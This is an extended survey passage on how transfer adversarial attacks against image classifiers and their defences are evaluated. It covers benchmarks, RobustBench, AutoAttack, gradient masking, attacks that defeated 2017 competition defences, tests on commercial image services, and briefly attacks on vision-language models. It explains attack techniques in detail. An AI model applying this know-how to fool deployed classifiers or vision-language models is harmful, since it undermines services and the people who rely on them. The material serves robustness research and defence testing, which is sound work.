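Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible they are. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, criticise evaluations that measure only how well attacks transfer and ignore how easily people notice them. Suppose that one attack changes every colour value by 16 and another changes only a quarter of the values by 16. Both use the full budget of 16, but the root mean square change is 16 for the first and 8 for the second. In the 2026 benchmark, DiffAttack uses an image generator to make its changes look natural. It ranks fifth among seven generation-based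 attacks, since success rate does not measure how hard the changes are to see.

It is less clear how much this distorts existing rankings. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) found little correlation between the overall size of perturbations and how well they transferred. Attacks on the same surrogate made changes of roughly similar size. But overall size is only a rough guide to visibility, because people notice a pattern on a plain sky more easily than the same amount of noise in fur.

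### Other kinds of network

Yu and colleagues were mainly concerned with test networks that resemble the surrogate. They built attacks on seven surrogates, with a standard budget of 16, and tried them on 18 networks: four convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. The units in spiking networks send brief pulses instead of continuous values. Dynamic networks first process a reduced picture, then process parts of it in more detail if their confidence is low. The success rates count only pictures that had already fooled the surrogate.

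With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the plain iterated attack fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, 49.0% of the time. It fooled the largest ViT 1.0% of the time. A test on convolutional networks alone would also have picked the wrong attack for transformers. LinBP and SGM both change how the gradient passes back through the surrogate. LinBP ignores some of the network's nonlinear operations, and SGM gives more weight to the shortcuts:

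| Unseen network | LinBP | SGM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.5% | 85.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 84.6% |
| Inception v3 | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Swin-B | 11.3% | 14.6% |

The 2026 benchmark confirms only part of this reversal. LinBP again does better than SGM on VGG-16, by 87.7% to 73.2%. Of the four transformers, SGM does better on two, the attacks tie on ViT, and LinBP is slightly ahead on the fourth.

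A wider pool of networks does not show which attack is best, because the average still depends on which networks are in the pool, as in the tournaments. For example, over the 17 networks other than ResNet-50, the momentum attack averages 32.7% and IR, which penalises interactions between different parts of the perturbation, averages 31.6%. Without the four spiking networks, IR leads by 22.9% to 21.1%. Few people use spiking networks, so the second comparison is probably more relevant to most attackers, but neither attack is better in general.

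Yu and colleagues propose three scores instead of a plain average: success against a combined classifier that averages the outputs of all 18 networks, the number of networks that a picture fools, and the share of pictures that fool every network. The most successful attack, random resizing and padding with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, fooled the combined classifier 36.6% of the time. Its pictures fooled an average of 9.4 networks, but only 5.6% of them fooled all 18. Yu and colleagues say the low scores confirm that earlier work overestimated transfer. The low success rates on transformers support this better than the third score, which is weak evidence because a single resistant network can reduce it to zero.

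Those rates have since risen sharply. No attack that Yu and colleagues built on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 more than 13.4% of the time, whereas OPS fooled ViT 90.6% of the time in a 2026 test. Differences between the tests explain part of the gap, since the momentum attack scored 6.2% in the older test and 14.5% in the newer one. The rest is far too large for different images or ways of counting to explain. Poor transfer from convolutional networks to transformers was a limitation of the attacks of that time, but the advice to test on several kinds of network still holds.

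### What remains unknown about an unknown classifier

In most transfer experiments, the attacker has no access to the target classifier's parameters, but the surrogate and target learned from the same images and choose from the same list of labels. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) list 18 earlier attacks. The surrogates and targets shared labels in all 18 cases and training data in nearly all of them. They argue that such tests exaggerate the danger from an attacker who has access to neither the training data nor the labels.

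To avoid this overlap, they collected about two million pictures from Flickr and Google, using the names of ImageNet's categories. They picked up to 25 categories and trained surrogates on about 1,000 pictures per category. With these they trained a network to produce universal perturbations, which an attacker can add to any picture without a new calculation. They then tried the perturbations on three ImageNet networks that had learned from none of the collected pictures. For comparison, they repeated the test with ordinary ImageNet networks as surrogates. The table gives the average fall in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points:

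| Surrogates | 14 categories, separate data | 24 categories, separate data | 1,000 categories, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

The attacks did best when the surrogate shared the target's training data and labels. They did 4 to 14 points worse when the surrogate was trained on 24 categories. Jalwana and colleagues call the usual practice of sharing data and labels a critical flaw, but their figures suggest a more moderate conclusion, since the attacks kept 81% to 93% of their effect without it. An attacker who can download a few thousand pictures of each relevant kind of object is not much worse off than one who has the original training set.

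The experiment does not isolate the effect of shared data. The ImageNet surrogates were also trained on about 40 times as many categories and far more pictures, and either difference could have made them better surrogates. The targets, ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, were less unknown than the word "pure" in the title implies, because every group of surrogates contained close relatives of at least two of them. Jalwana and colleagues measured success on only six categories, all of which their larger surrogates had been trained to recognise, and they do not state the perturbation budget. Their result may not apply to attacks that compute a new perturbation for each picture.

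How similar the surrogate should be to the target depends on whether the test is meant to check a defence or an attack. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to start with a surrogate as similar to it as possible, trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an ordinary network, that network is a good first surrogate. This is reasonable because a defence should withstand attackers who guess well. But a similar surrogate makes the test too easy for an attack that is claimed to work on unknown classifiers. Even with a similar surrogate, a failed transfer is poor evidence for a defence. As *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* points out, a defence can appear robust to examples built on the original network merely because it has different weaknesses.

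### Attacks on strong defences

Most transfer benchmarks use fairly old defences, but *RobustBlack* takes its targets from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by accuracy under AutoAttack's four attacks. *RobustBlack* uses 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4, a quarter of the budget in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

Its first test compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. An attack called LGV, which collects many versions of a surrogate by training it further at a high learning rate, fooled the ordinary network 90.1% of the time. But none of the 13 attacks, including four that could query the target network, fooled the adversarially trained one as much as 17% of the time.

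Against the strongest defences the attacks did worse still. These are the success rates against an adversarially trained transformer called Swin-L, one of the best defences on the leaderboard:

| Attack on Swin-L | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Momentum attack, ordinary surrogate | 0.6% |
| Best attack without queries, ordinary surrogate | 1.1% |
| Square, which relies on queries alone | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | 26.0% |

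A defender who tested Swin-L only with these transfer attacks would have found failures on about one picture in a hundred, while AutoAttack found them on one in four at the same budget. The results in *RobustBlack* only partly support its conclusion that robustness against AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to robustness against attackers without inside knowledge. Among the four best adversarially trained networks, a better score against AutoAttack no longer meant a better score against the other attacks. The defence in second place on the leaderboard combines a hardened network with an ordinary one, and several attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much lower-ranked defences. *RobustBlack* suggests that the ordinary half resembles the ordinary surrogates. An attacker who expected such a combination could target that half.

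All of these transfer attacks used undefended surrogates, which an attacker who expected a hardened target would be unlikely to choose. When *RobustBlack* replaced them with hardened surrogates, success rates against hardened targets rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Against Swin-L, Ghost rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, and BASES, which uses queries to adjust how much weight it gives each surrogate, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Some of the gain for BASES may come from similarity between surrogate and target, because its new surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design by the same researchers. This can't explain the gain for Ghost, whose only surrogate was a convolutional network from another group.

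Against an undefended ResNet-50, hardened surrogates did worse than ordinary ones by 35.2 points on average. Ghost's success rate fell from 49.4% to 18.0%. An attacker who knows nothing about the target therefore has to guess whether it is hardened. With a hardened surrogate, Ghost gains 7.6 points against Swin-L but loses 31.4 against the undefended ResNet-50. If these were the only possible targets, Ghost would do better with a hardened surrogate only if the chance of facing Swin-L were above 80%.

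*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found almost the reverse, that a hardened surrogate was far more successful than an ordinary one against undefended networks. It used a budget of 16 instead of 4, which is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Attacks on hardened networks tend to produce broad changes that resemble real features of objects, and these may need a large budget to affect an ordinary network. The surrogates also differed, and nobody appears to have run both experiments with the same networks at both budgets.

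### Benchmarks compared with tournaments

A benchmark is much better than a tournament for finding out why one attack beats another. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack and the plain iterated attack differ only in momentum, so momentum must account for the rise from 21.7% to 33.1% on unseen classifiers. The leading attacks in the 2017 tournament differed in their surrogates, steps and transformations, and partly in how well their designers had guessed the defences.

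Unlike competitors, the defenders in a benchmark do not respond to new attacks. The five defences tested in 2026 include the kind of denoiser that won the defence track in 2017, and OPS fools it on 98.1% of the pictures. Its designers had never seen OPS. A team that could study OPS before the next round of a competition might train a new denoiser on its pictures, much as one team in 2018 programmed its defence to distrust the label "jigsaw puzzle". The benchmark cannot measure how well OPS would work against a defence adapted to it.

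The attacks don't adapt to their opponents either. Most of them use the same undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate against every defence, even where a hardened surrogate would clearly work better. Using one surrogate throughout makes the attacks comparable, but it also makes strong defences look safer than they are.

Benchmarks also don't test attacks on secret pictures, as a tournament final does. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use the 1,000 pictures that the organisers released for practice in 2017, and many researchers have developed attacks on them since. Researchers have also had years to learn what works on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception v3. Even if no one deliberately tuned an attack to these pictures and networks, the published methods are probably those that happened to suit them. Running the leading attacks on new pictures and privately trained classifiers would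 show how much of the recent progress depends on the familiar ones.

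## Winning defences attacked with full knowledge

The attackers in the 2017 final could not see the defences they faced. In 2018, two groups of researchers attacked the methods behind the first- and second-placed defences with full knowledge of how they worked, and cut their accuracy to zero or close to it.

### The denoiser

Liao and colleagues had tested their denoiser against attackers who knew the classifier but did not know that a denoiser stood in front of it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave the attacker both. If f is the classifier, D the denoising network and J the loss, the two kinds of attacker follow different gradients:

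unaware of the denoiser: ∇ₓ J(f(x), y)

aware of the denoiser: ∇ₓ J(f(x − D(x)), y)

The second attacker treats the denoiser and the classifier as one long network. This takes no special technique, because the denoiser is also an ordinary, differentiable neural network. Athalye and Carlini used projected gradient descent, which is essentially the iterated attack of 2016, on the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released. At a budget of 4, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. When they tried to make the classifier output randomly chosen labels, they succeeded every time. The defence had scored 95.3% in the competition, where the average budget was 10.

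Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues got the same result at a budget of 2 in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The defence was 75% accurate on examples built on the bare classifier, hardly less than on clean pictures, but 0% accurate under the end-to-end attack.

### Why the transferred examples missed

Uesato and colleagues argue that a defence may resist transferred examples only because its weaknesses differ from those of the surrogate. In an invented example, a classifier looks at two colour values and outputs "dog" if their sum is more than 180. In one picture of a dog, both values are 100. An attacker who can change each value by up to 16 lowers both to 84, so the sum is 168 and the classifier gets the picture wrong.

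We can put a filter in front of the classifier that leaves the first value alone and replaces the second value, b, with 200 − b. The clean picture passes through unchanged. The attacked picture comes out as 84 and 116, which add up to 200, so the classifier outputs "dog" again and the transferred attack fails. But an attacker who knows about the filter can lower the first value to 84 and raise the second to 116. The filter turns these into 84 and 84, so the classifier fails as before, and the attacker has needed only changes of the same size as in the original attack.

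Uesato and colleagues call the difference between a defence's true and measured vulnerability its obscurity to a particular attack:

obscurity = L − L̂

If we count errors, L is the share of pictures for which some permitted change would produce a wrong label, and L̂ is the share for which the attack finds one. At a budget of 2, L for the denoiser was 100% and L̂ under transferred examples was 25%, so its obscurity to that attack was 75 percentage points. The denoiser had no obscurity to the end-to-end attack.

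L is usually unknown, but a tester can still ask in advance whether an attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. A transfer test may not find them, however much computing power the tester has, because even a perfect attack on the surrogate may fail against the defence.

### Averaging over the randomness

The second-placed defence relied on random resizing and padding. The classifier receives the picture at a new size and position each time, so a gradient calculated for one combination may be wrong for the next. The designers had tested an attack that averaged over 21 fixed combinations, and Inception v3 still correctly labelled 32.8% of the pictures it had got right before the attack. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible, and doubted that it would converge.

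Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed combinations, much as an ordinary attack overfits to a single surrogate. They drew new combinations at every step instead and averaged the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ J(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ J(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ(i = 1 to k) ∇ₓ J(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Here t is the random resizing and padding, E is the average over all its possible outcomes, and t₁ to t_k are the k outcomes drawn at this step. The first equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker doesn't need to try every combination, because the gradient estimated from a random sample is correct on average.

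Suppose raising a colour value would increase the loss under 60% of the combinations and reduce it by the same amount under the other 40%. An attacker who draws one combination moves the value the wrong way 40% of the time. An attacker who averages over 100 draws does so only about 2% of the time.

With this method, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of about 8, and hit randomly chosen targets 100% of the time. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten random trials. Uesato and colleagues used fresh draws in much the same way and reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1% at a budget of 2.

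These tests broke the method, not the program entered in the 2017 competition. Athalye and colleagues put the random operations in front of an undefended Inception v3, whereas the entry used a hardened network and averaged its answers over 30 random draws. The hardened network might have kept some accuracy under attack. Averaging would probably not have helped much, because it also makes the classifier's answers steadier for the attacker.

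### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients if they give an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Random resizing does this, but the denoiser's gradients were usable, and its designers had not tested it against an attacker who used them.

Masking has other causes besides randomness. A defence that repeatedly adjusts the picture before classifying it can create such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. Rounding and image compression can remove the gradient altogether. For example, a filter that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 produces output shaped like a staircase. The gradient is zero on each stair, but over a longer distance the output rises as fast as the input. Athalye and colleagues exploit this by running the real filter forwards and then calculating the gradient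 as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. The result is slightly wrong at each step of the attack but good enough over many steps.

Uesato and colleagues avoid the gradient entirely. They choose a random list v of +1s and −1s, one for each colour value, and measure the loss after a small shift δ in that direction and in the opposite one:

estimated gradient = v · [ J(x + δv) − J(x − δv) ] / (2δ)

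They average this over many random lists. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, but takes far more computation than calculating a true gradient. At a budget of 2, it reduced the accuracy of a defence based on JPEG compression to 0%, whereas transferred examples had only reduced it to 15%.

Masked gradients were common in defences at the time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers had claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers' new attacks defeated six of them completely and the seventh partly.

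Adversarial training held up far better than the denoiser, which lost 75 points of accuracy to a single well-chosen attack. Athalye and colleagues list an accuracy of 47% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8, and could not disprove its designers' claims. Uesato and colleagues tried their gradient-free attack on a similar network and found that only 0.2% of pictures withstood the gradient attack but not theirs. The RobustBench leaderboard now gives 44.04% for the original work on the method, so years of stronger attacks have lowered its accuracy by only about three points.

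### What a defender may keep secret

Athalye and Carlini would let defenders keep only the exact parameters of a defence secret. In their view, even an attacker without inside knowledge should be assumed to know that the defence is in use. They see no practical use in security against attackers who are unaware of the defence, because any serious attacker would consider that there might be one and try to get round it. Athalye and colleagues would also let the attacker make queries, and they object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power.

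The argument about what attackers will learn is convincing, but the tests on the denoiser went further than this standard requires, because they also gave the attacker the exact parameters. An accuracy of 0% under those conditions does not show how well an attacker would do who knew the design but had to train their own copy. Athalye and Carlini say that, in their experience, defences that fail against attackers with full knowledge also tend to fail against attackers without it. Later results support this for the denoiser. In the 2026 transfer benchmark, the OPS attack fooled this kind of defence almost every time using an undefended surrogate, although its budget of 16 was four times that of the earlier tests.

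Others think that resistance to transferred examples is valuable in itself. Uesato and colleagues themselves credit the denoiser, random resizing and ensemble adversarial training with significant progress against attackers who do not know the defence. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that assuming full knowledge is unrealistic and makes defenders give up too much clean accuracy. An operator can keep a model's parameters private and watch for suspicious series of queries, but these measures don't stop attacks built on public models, which take little effort. The attacker assumed in *PubDef* can use any public model for the task and any known attack, but can't train a network or use queries to search for a change that works.

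Their defence, PubDef, is a close relative of ensemble adversarial training. It trains one network on clean pictures and on examples transferred from three or four public models, chosen to cover different kinds of training: ordinary, hardened against attacks, and hardened against blur, noise and similar damage. For the test, Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, which gives 264 attacks, and scored each defence against the worst one. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

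| Training | Clean accuracy | Worst of 264 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef loses less than two percentage points of clean accuracy, while adversarial training loses 17. PubDef's accuracy falls only from 70.6% against the attacks it was trained on to 63.0% against the worst of the others. However, an attacker with full knowledge reduces its accuracy to 0% with an ordinary iterated attack.

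The comparison with adversarial training may be less favourable to PubDef than it looks. *RobustBlack* lists 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, at a budget of 4, for a hardened ResNet-50 from the same researchers as the hardened network that Sitawarin and colleagues tested on ImageNet. If the budgets match, transferred examples lowered that network's accuracy nearly as much as attacks with full knowledge. This is unusual. In *RobustBlack*, none of ten transfer attacks with an ordinary surrogate fooled the hardened ResNet-50 more than 2.9% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the hardened network that Sitawarin and colleagues tested kept 68.8% accuracy against transferred examples, while RobustBench gives about 58% for what seems to be the same network. Most likely, the 24 public models included the hardened ImageNet network or a close relative. The test would then be fair for someone who deploys a downloaded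 hardened network, but not for someone who trains one privately.

Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge two limits of PubDef. It is suitable only where the parameters stay secret, and a well-funded attacker could collect pictures, train a private surrogate and perhaps get past it. The second limit is the weak point of their argument, because Jalwana and colleagues later trained effective surrogates on pictures they collected from the web.

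The assumption about queries matters just as much. On CIFAR-10, the query attack Square reduced PubDef's accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8% with 1,000 queries per picture. Adding random noise to each query raised accuracy under attack to 79.8%, slightly better than adversarial training with the same noise (78.9%), but lowered PubDef's clean accuracy to 88.9%. As with random resizing, an attacker could probably weaken this protection by repeating queries and averaging the answers, though this would make the attack slower and easier to notice.

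Nobody appears to have published an independent test of PubDef. For now, it is a promising defence for a private model behind a well-monitored service, but it is unsuitable for software that runs on the customer's device, where an attacker can extract the model's parameters.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers now usually begin a full-knowledge test with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that a designer cannot get a good score by tuning an attack badly. The first two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between category scores, which still works when the network is so confident that the ordinary loss has almost no gradient. The third looks for the smallest change that gives the image a different label. The fourth, Square, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps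 those that help the attack. Because it needs no gradient, it can expose a defence that only hides its gradients. The final score counts an image in the defence's favour only if all four attacks fail on it.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, excludes from its leaderboard any classifier that behaves randomly or runs an optimisation loop on each image, because fixed attacks are unreliable against such defences. These rules would have excluded random resizing but allowed the 2017 denoiser, which would have scored about zero.

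Fixed attacks can still miss weaknesses peculiar to one defence. This is why researchers also need adaptive attacks, which somebody designs after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. If the designers change the defence afterwards, they need a new adaptive attack. RobustBench invites such attacks, particularly where AutoAttack's own checks suggest that its result is unreliable, and shows the best known result beside the original one. Three CIFAR-10 entries in its April 2026 ranking show how large the difference can be:

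| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, which filters a hardened network's features | 75.28% | 73.10% | a gradient attack that replaces the filter on the way back |
| Neural ODE block added to a hardened network | 71.28% | 64.20% | examples transferred from the hardened network |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 18.50% | 7.40% | mainly Square, restarted 30 times |

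MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone but comes second to a network with 73.71%. In the middle row, the added block seemed to raise the original hardened network's robustness by almost five points from 66.56%. It took a transfer attack to show that the block actually lowered robustness by about two points.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench's hardened networks score between 26% and about 64% under AutoAttack, the top figure being the leading score on the leaderboard in 2026. Their clean accuracies are between 50% and 84%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating the previous record by 11.4 points with a very large transformer trained on pictures from the web. If that record was the 59.56% that *RobustBlack* gives for Swin-L, the new network would score about 71%. This is above the range in *VanillaBench*,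 so the network was probably not on the leaderboard.

### Why the score is an upper bound

The leaderboard score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed tomorrow on pictures that survived all four of today's. (This holds for the tested pictures. On others the robust accuracy could be slightly higher by chance: with 5,000 test pictures and a score of 64%, the standard error is about 0.7 points.)

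*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares AutoAttack with a 100-step gradient attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which gives an idea of how much a stronger attack can lower the bound. For the 11 least robust of its additional RobustBench networks, scores were 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. AutoAttack also reversed the order of two of these networks. A hardened WideResNet scored 48.4% and a small transformer 46.0% under the gradient attack, but under AutoAttack the WideResNet scored 42.4% and the transformer 43.1%, a difference of only seven pictures.

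A mathematical proof can supply the missing lower bound on robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.4 points apart. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, far below that of the leading networks, for which the leaderboard gives no such proof.

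These figures also apply only to changes within the pixel cap. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others.

### A test procedure for defences against unknown attackers

The following procedure would test both what a defence does against outsiders and how much of that depends on secrecy:

1. State the claim first: the budget, what the attacker knows, and how many queries the attacker may make.
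2. Run transfer attacks from the bare classifier without its preprocessing, from ordinary and hardened public networks, and from several networks at once. Then train a second copy of the defence and use that as a surrogate, which is the case where the attacker knows everything except the parameters.
3. Run query attacks up to the stated limit and well beyond it. If the defence is random, repeat the queries and average the answers.
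4. Run AutoAttack on the whole defence, including any preprocessing.
5. Ask someone who did not design the defence to build an adaptive attack, with averaged gradients for random parts and replacement gradients for parts that have none.

At each stage, a picture should count as correct only if the defence has classified it correctly under every attack so far. The second step should include adversarially trained surrogates because, in *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested 36 models and found that adversarial examples made on such networks transfer better than those made on ordinary ones.

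The best attack for one stage may be a poor choice for another. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues attacked a hardened ResNet-50. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, OPS fooled it 2.2% of the time and the plain iterated attack 0.4%. With full access to the hardened model, the plain attack fooled it 32.2% of the time and OPS 13.4%.

Disagreements between the stages are informative:

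| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Transfer attacks fail but AutoAttack or an adaptive attack succeeds | The defence has weaknesses that the surrogates lack, and its protection depends on secrecy |
| Transfer or query attacks succeed on pictures that survived the gradient attacks | The defence masks its gradients |
| A single step does more damage than many small ones | The iterated attack is getting stuck |
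| A much larger budget hardly helps, or even unlimited changes don't always succeed | The attack is faulty, since an unlimited change could replace the whole picture |
| A well-designed adaptive attack finds little that AutoAttack missed | The measured score may be close to the true one |

An attacker with full knowledge can also use transferred examples, so full knowledge should never produce a weaker attack. One of the nine ICLR defences, which recoded each colour value as a row of ones and zeros, broke this rule. Its designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an iterated attack with full access, but examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%. When Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient, accuracy fell to 30%, below that of adversarial training alone.

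Transfer attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. *RobustBlack* tested three networks hardened in the same way. AutoAttack succeeded against the smallest, a ResNet-18, 50.5% of the time, compared with 43.8% for a ResNet-50 and 42.9% for a WideResNet. But the ResNet-18 looked the most robust under all ten transfer attacks, probably because their surrogate, an ordinary WideResNet, was more similar to the other two networks.

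## Tests on deployed systems

Outsiders cannot run a full-knowledge test on a commercial image service, because only its owner has the parameters. They can only send it pictures and read the answers. Testing a service this way removes some of the help that attackers get in the laboratory, where, as Jalwana and colleagues complained, the surrogate and target usually share training pictures and a list of labels.

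### Four commercial image services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested the image recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They made 36,000 adversarial pictures by altering 200 ImageNet pictures, drawn from ten categories, in 180 ways each. These alterations combined nine attacks with surrogates that differed in architecture, depth and training. The perturbation budget was about 25 out of 255, and the researchers concede that some of the noise was visible. They built the pictures on their own surrogates and used the services only to see which labels they returned.

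Scoring the answers is harder than in the laboratory, because a service returns a list of labels from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence. Amazon's service labelled a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%), and a picture of the digit zero "Text", "Number" and "Symbol". All of these labels are true, but a scoring rule that required the exact name in first place would count both results as errors.

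Mao and colleagues therefore went through each service's answers to the unaltered pictures and listed by hand the labels they would accept for each category. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose services give low confidences to many labels. An altered picture counts towards the misclassification rate if no acceptable label for its original category remains. It counts towards the matching rate if an acceptable label remains for the wrong category that the surrogate had chosen.

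In an invented example, the picture shows a baseball, the attacker wants "orange", and the service answers "Sphere" 88%, "Fruit" 64%, "Sports" 55%, "Baseball" 31% and "Orange" 22%. The verdict depends on the rule:

| Matching rule | Misclassified? | Matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact names, above 50% | yes | no |
| Exact names, above 10% | no | yes |
| "Sports" also counts as baseball, above 50% | no | no |
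| "Fruit" also counts as orange, above 50% | yes | yes |

None of these rules is absurd, and a tester who chose one after seeing the answers could report almost anything.

A list of acceptable labels that is too short makes the misclassification rate too high and the matching rate too low, and a list that is too generous has the opposite effect. Mao and colleagues accepted "sports" for a baseball in some cases, but their lists may also have been too short. For example, if a service answered "dog" for every clean picture and "puppy" for an altered one, "puppy" would look like a mistake because it would not be on the list.

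### How much the attacks achieved

The table gives the average rates for attacks built on ResNet surrogates, each beside an estimate for one attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. The estimates come from the regression by Mao and colleagues, which assumes that switching attacks changes the rate by the same amount on every service.

| Service | Misclassified, all attacks | Misclassified, smallest-change attack | Matched, all attacks | Matched, smallest-change attack |
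|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 18.4% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 14.5% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 7.2% |

On Alibaba's service, more pictures were matched to the attacker's label than were misclassified. This can happen because the service returns a list of labels, which can contain both the right label and the attacker's. It could not happen with a classifier that gives only one label.

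Mao and colleagues conclude that even an inexperienced attacker can succeed more than 20% of the time on some services. That probably overstates the danger, because neither rate excludes the errors that the services make without any attack. The researchers found that the smallest-change attack hardly transfers, so its misclassification rate gives a rough idea of these errors. If so, most of the failures on Google's and Baidu's services were ordinary mistakes, or correct answers that the matching rule missed. The attacks still had some effect, since by the same regression the misclassification rate was about 12 percentage points higher for the single-step attack than for the smallest-change attack.

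In a second test, the services had to tell men from women, which avoids the problem of matching labels. Google's service did not offer this feature. The other three misclassified between 2.8% and 11.7% of the altered pictures on average. Alibaba's service did worse than Baidu's on pictures of women and better on pictures of men. Mao and colleagues rightly advise against ranking the companies by these results, because the order changes with the task, the direction of the error and probably the confidence threshold.

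### Laboratory findings that failed

The main purpose of the study was to check whether findings from academic networks hold for real services:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Partly failed: matching rates averaged 3% to 10% |
| Single-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones | Held for misclassification |
| Simpler surrogates are better | Failed |
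| VGG networks are the best surrogates | Failed: no architecture was best throughout |
| A larger cap on each pixel value helps | Partly held: the overall size of the change mattered more |
| A larger lead in raw scores on the surrogate helps | Failed: the lead in probability mattered instead |

Mao and colleagues tested whether the matching rates were above zero, but some of the matches may have existed before the attack, so the first result is less surprising than it seems.

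The single-step attack may have done better largely because it adds more noise, since it moves nearly every colour value by the whole budget. To test the effect of size, Mao and colleagues moved every value up or down by the full budget at random, drawing again until the surrogate made a mistake or they had tried 1,000 times. This fooled Google's service on 39.1% of the pictures, Baidu's on 36.7%, Alibaba's on 25.4% and Amazon's on 16.5%, which is more than many of the gradient attacks achieved. They take this as evidence that the overall size of a change drives transfer. A simpler explanation is that much of the damage came from plain noise rather than from weaknesses that the surrogates and services share. The single-step and ten-step attacks did equally well on matching rates, which fits this explanation. None of the nine attacks used momentum or several surrogates at once, so the study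 does not show how the better transfer attacks of the time would have done.

The evidence on surrogate depth is weak. Using VGG-16 as the surrogate instead of VGG-11 raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 points, but using the slightly shallower VGG-13 or the slightly deeper VGG-19 made no difference. Mao and colleagues infer that a surrogate of the right depth is best, but a quirk of one trained network would produce the same result.

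Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were about five points more accurate than those trained only on the ten categories. Using them lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0. If greater accuracy makes a surrogate more like the service, both rates should have risen, but a surrogate can evidently be better for one kind of attack and worse for the other.

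Apart from the test with random noise, all this evidence is correlational, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the services to find the causes. Nobody can repeat the study exactly, either. Amazon says its service keeps learning from new data, so the same pictures sent a year later may go to a different classifier. Testers can reduce this problem by sending the unaltered pictures in the same session and publishing the service's complete answers with their date, so that others can at least rescore them under a different rule.

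### Models that describe pictures in words

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have sent altered pictures to commercial vision-language models, which answer in sentences. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. The attack's target is a second picture instead of a label, and it succeeds if the model describes the altered picture as if it were the target. They used 100 pictures from the 2017 competition, a budget of 16 and three public surrogates trained on images paired with text.

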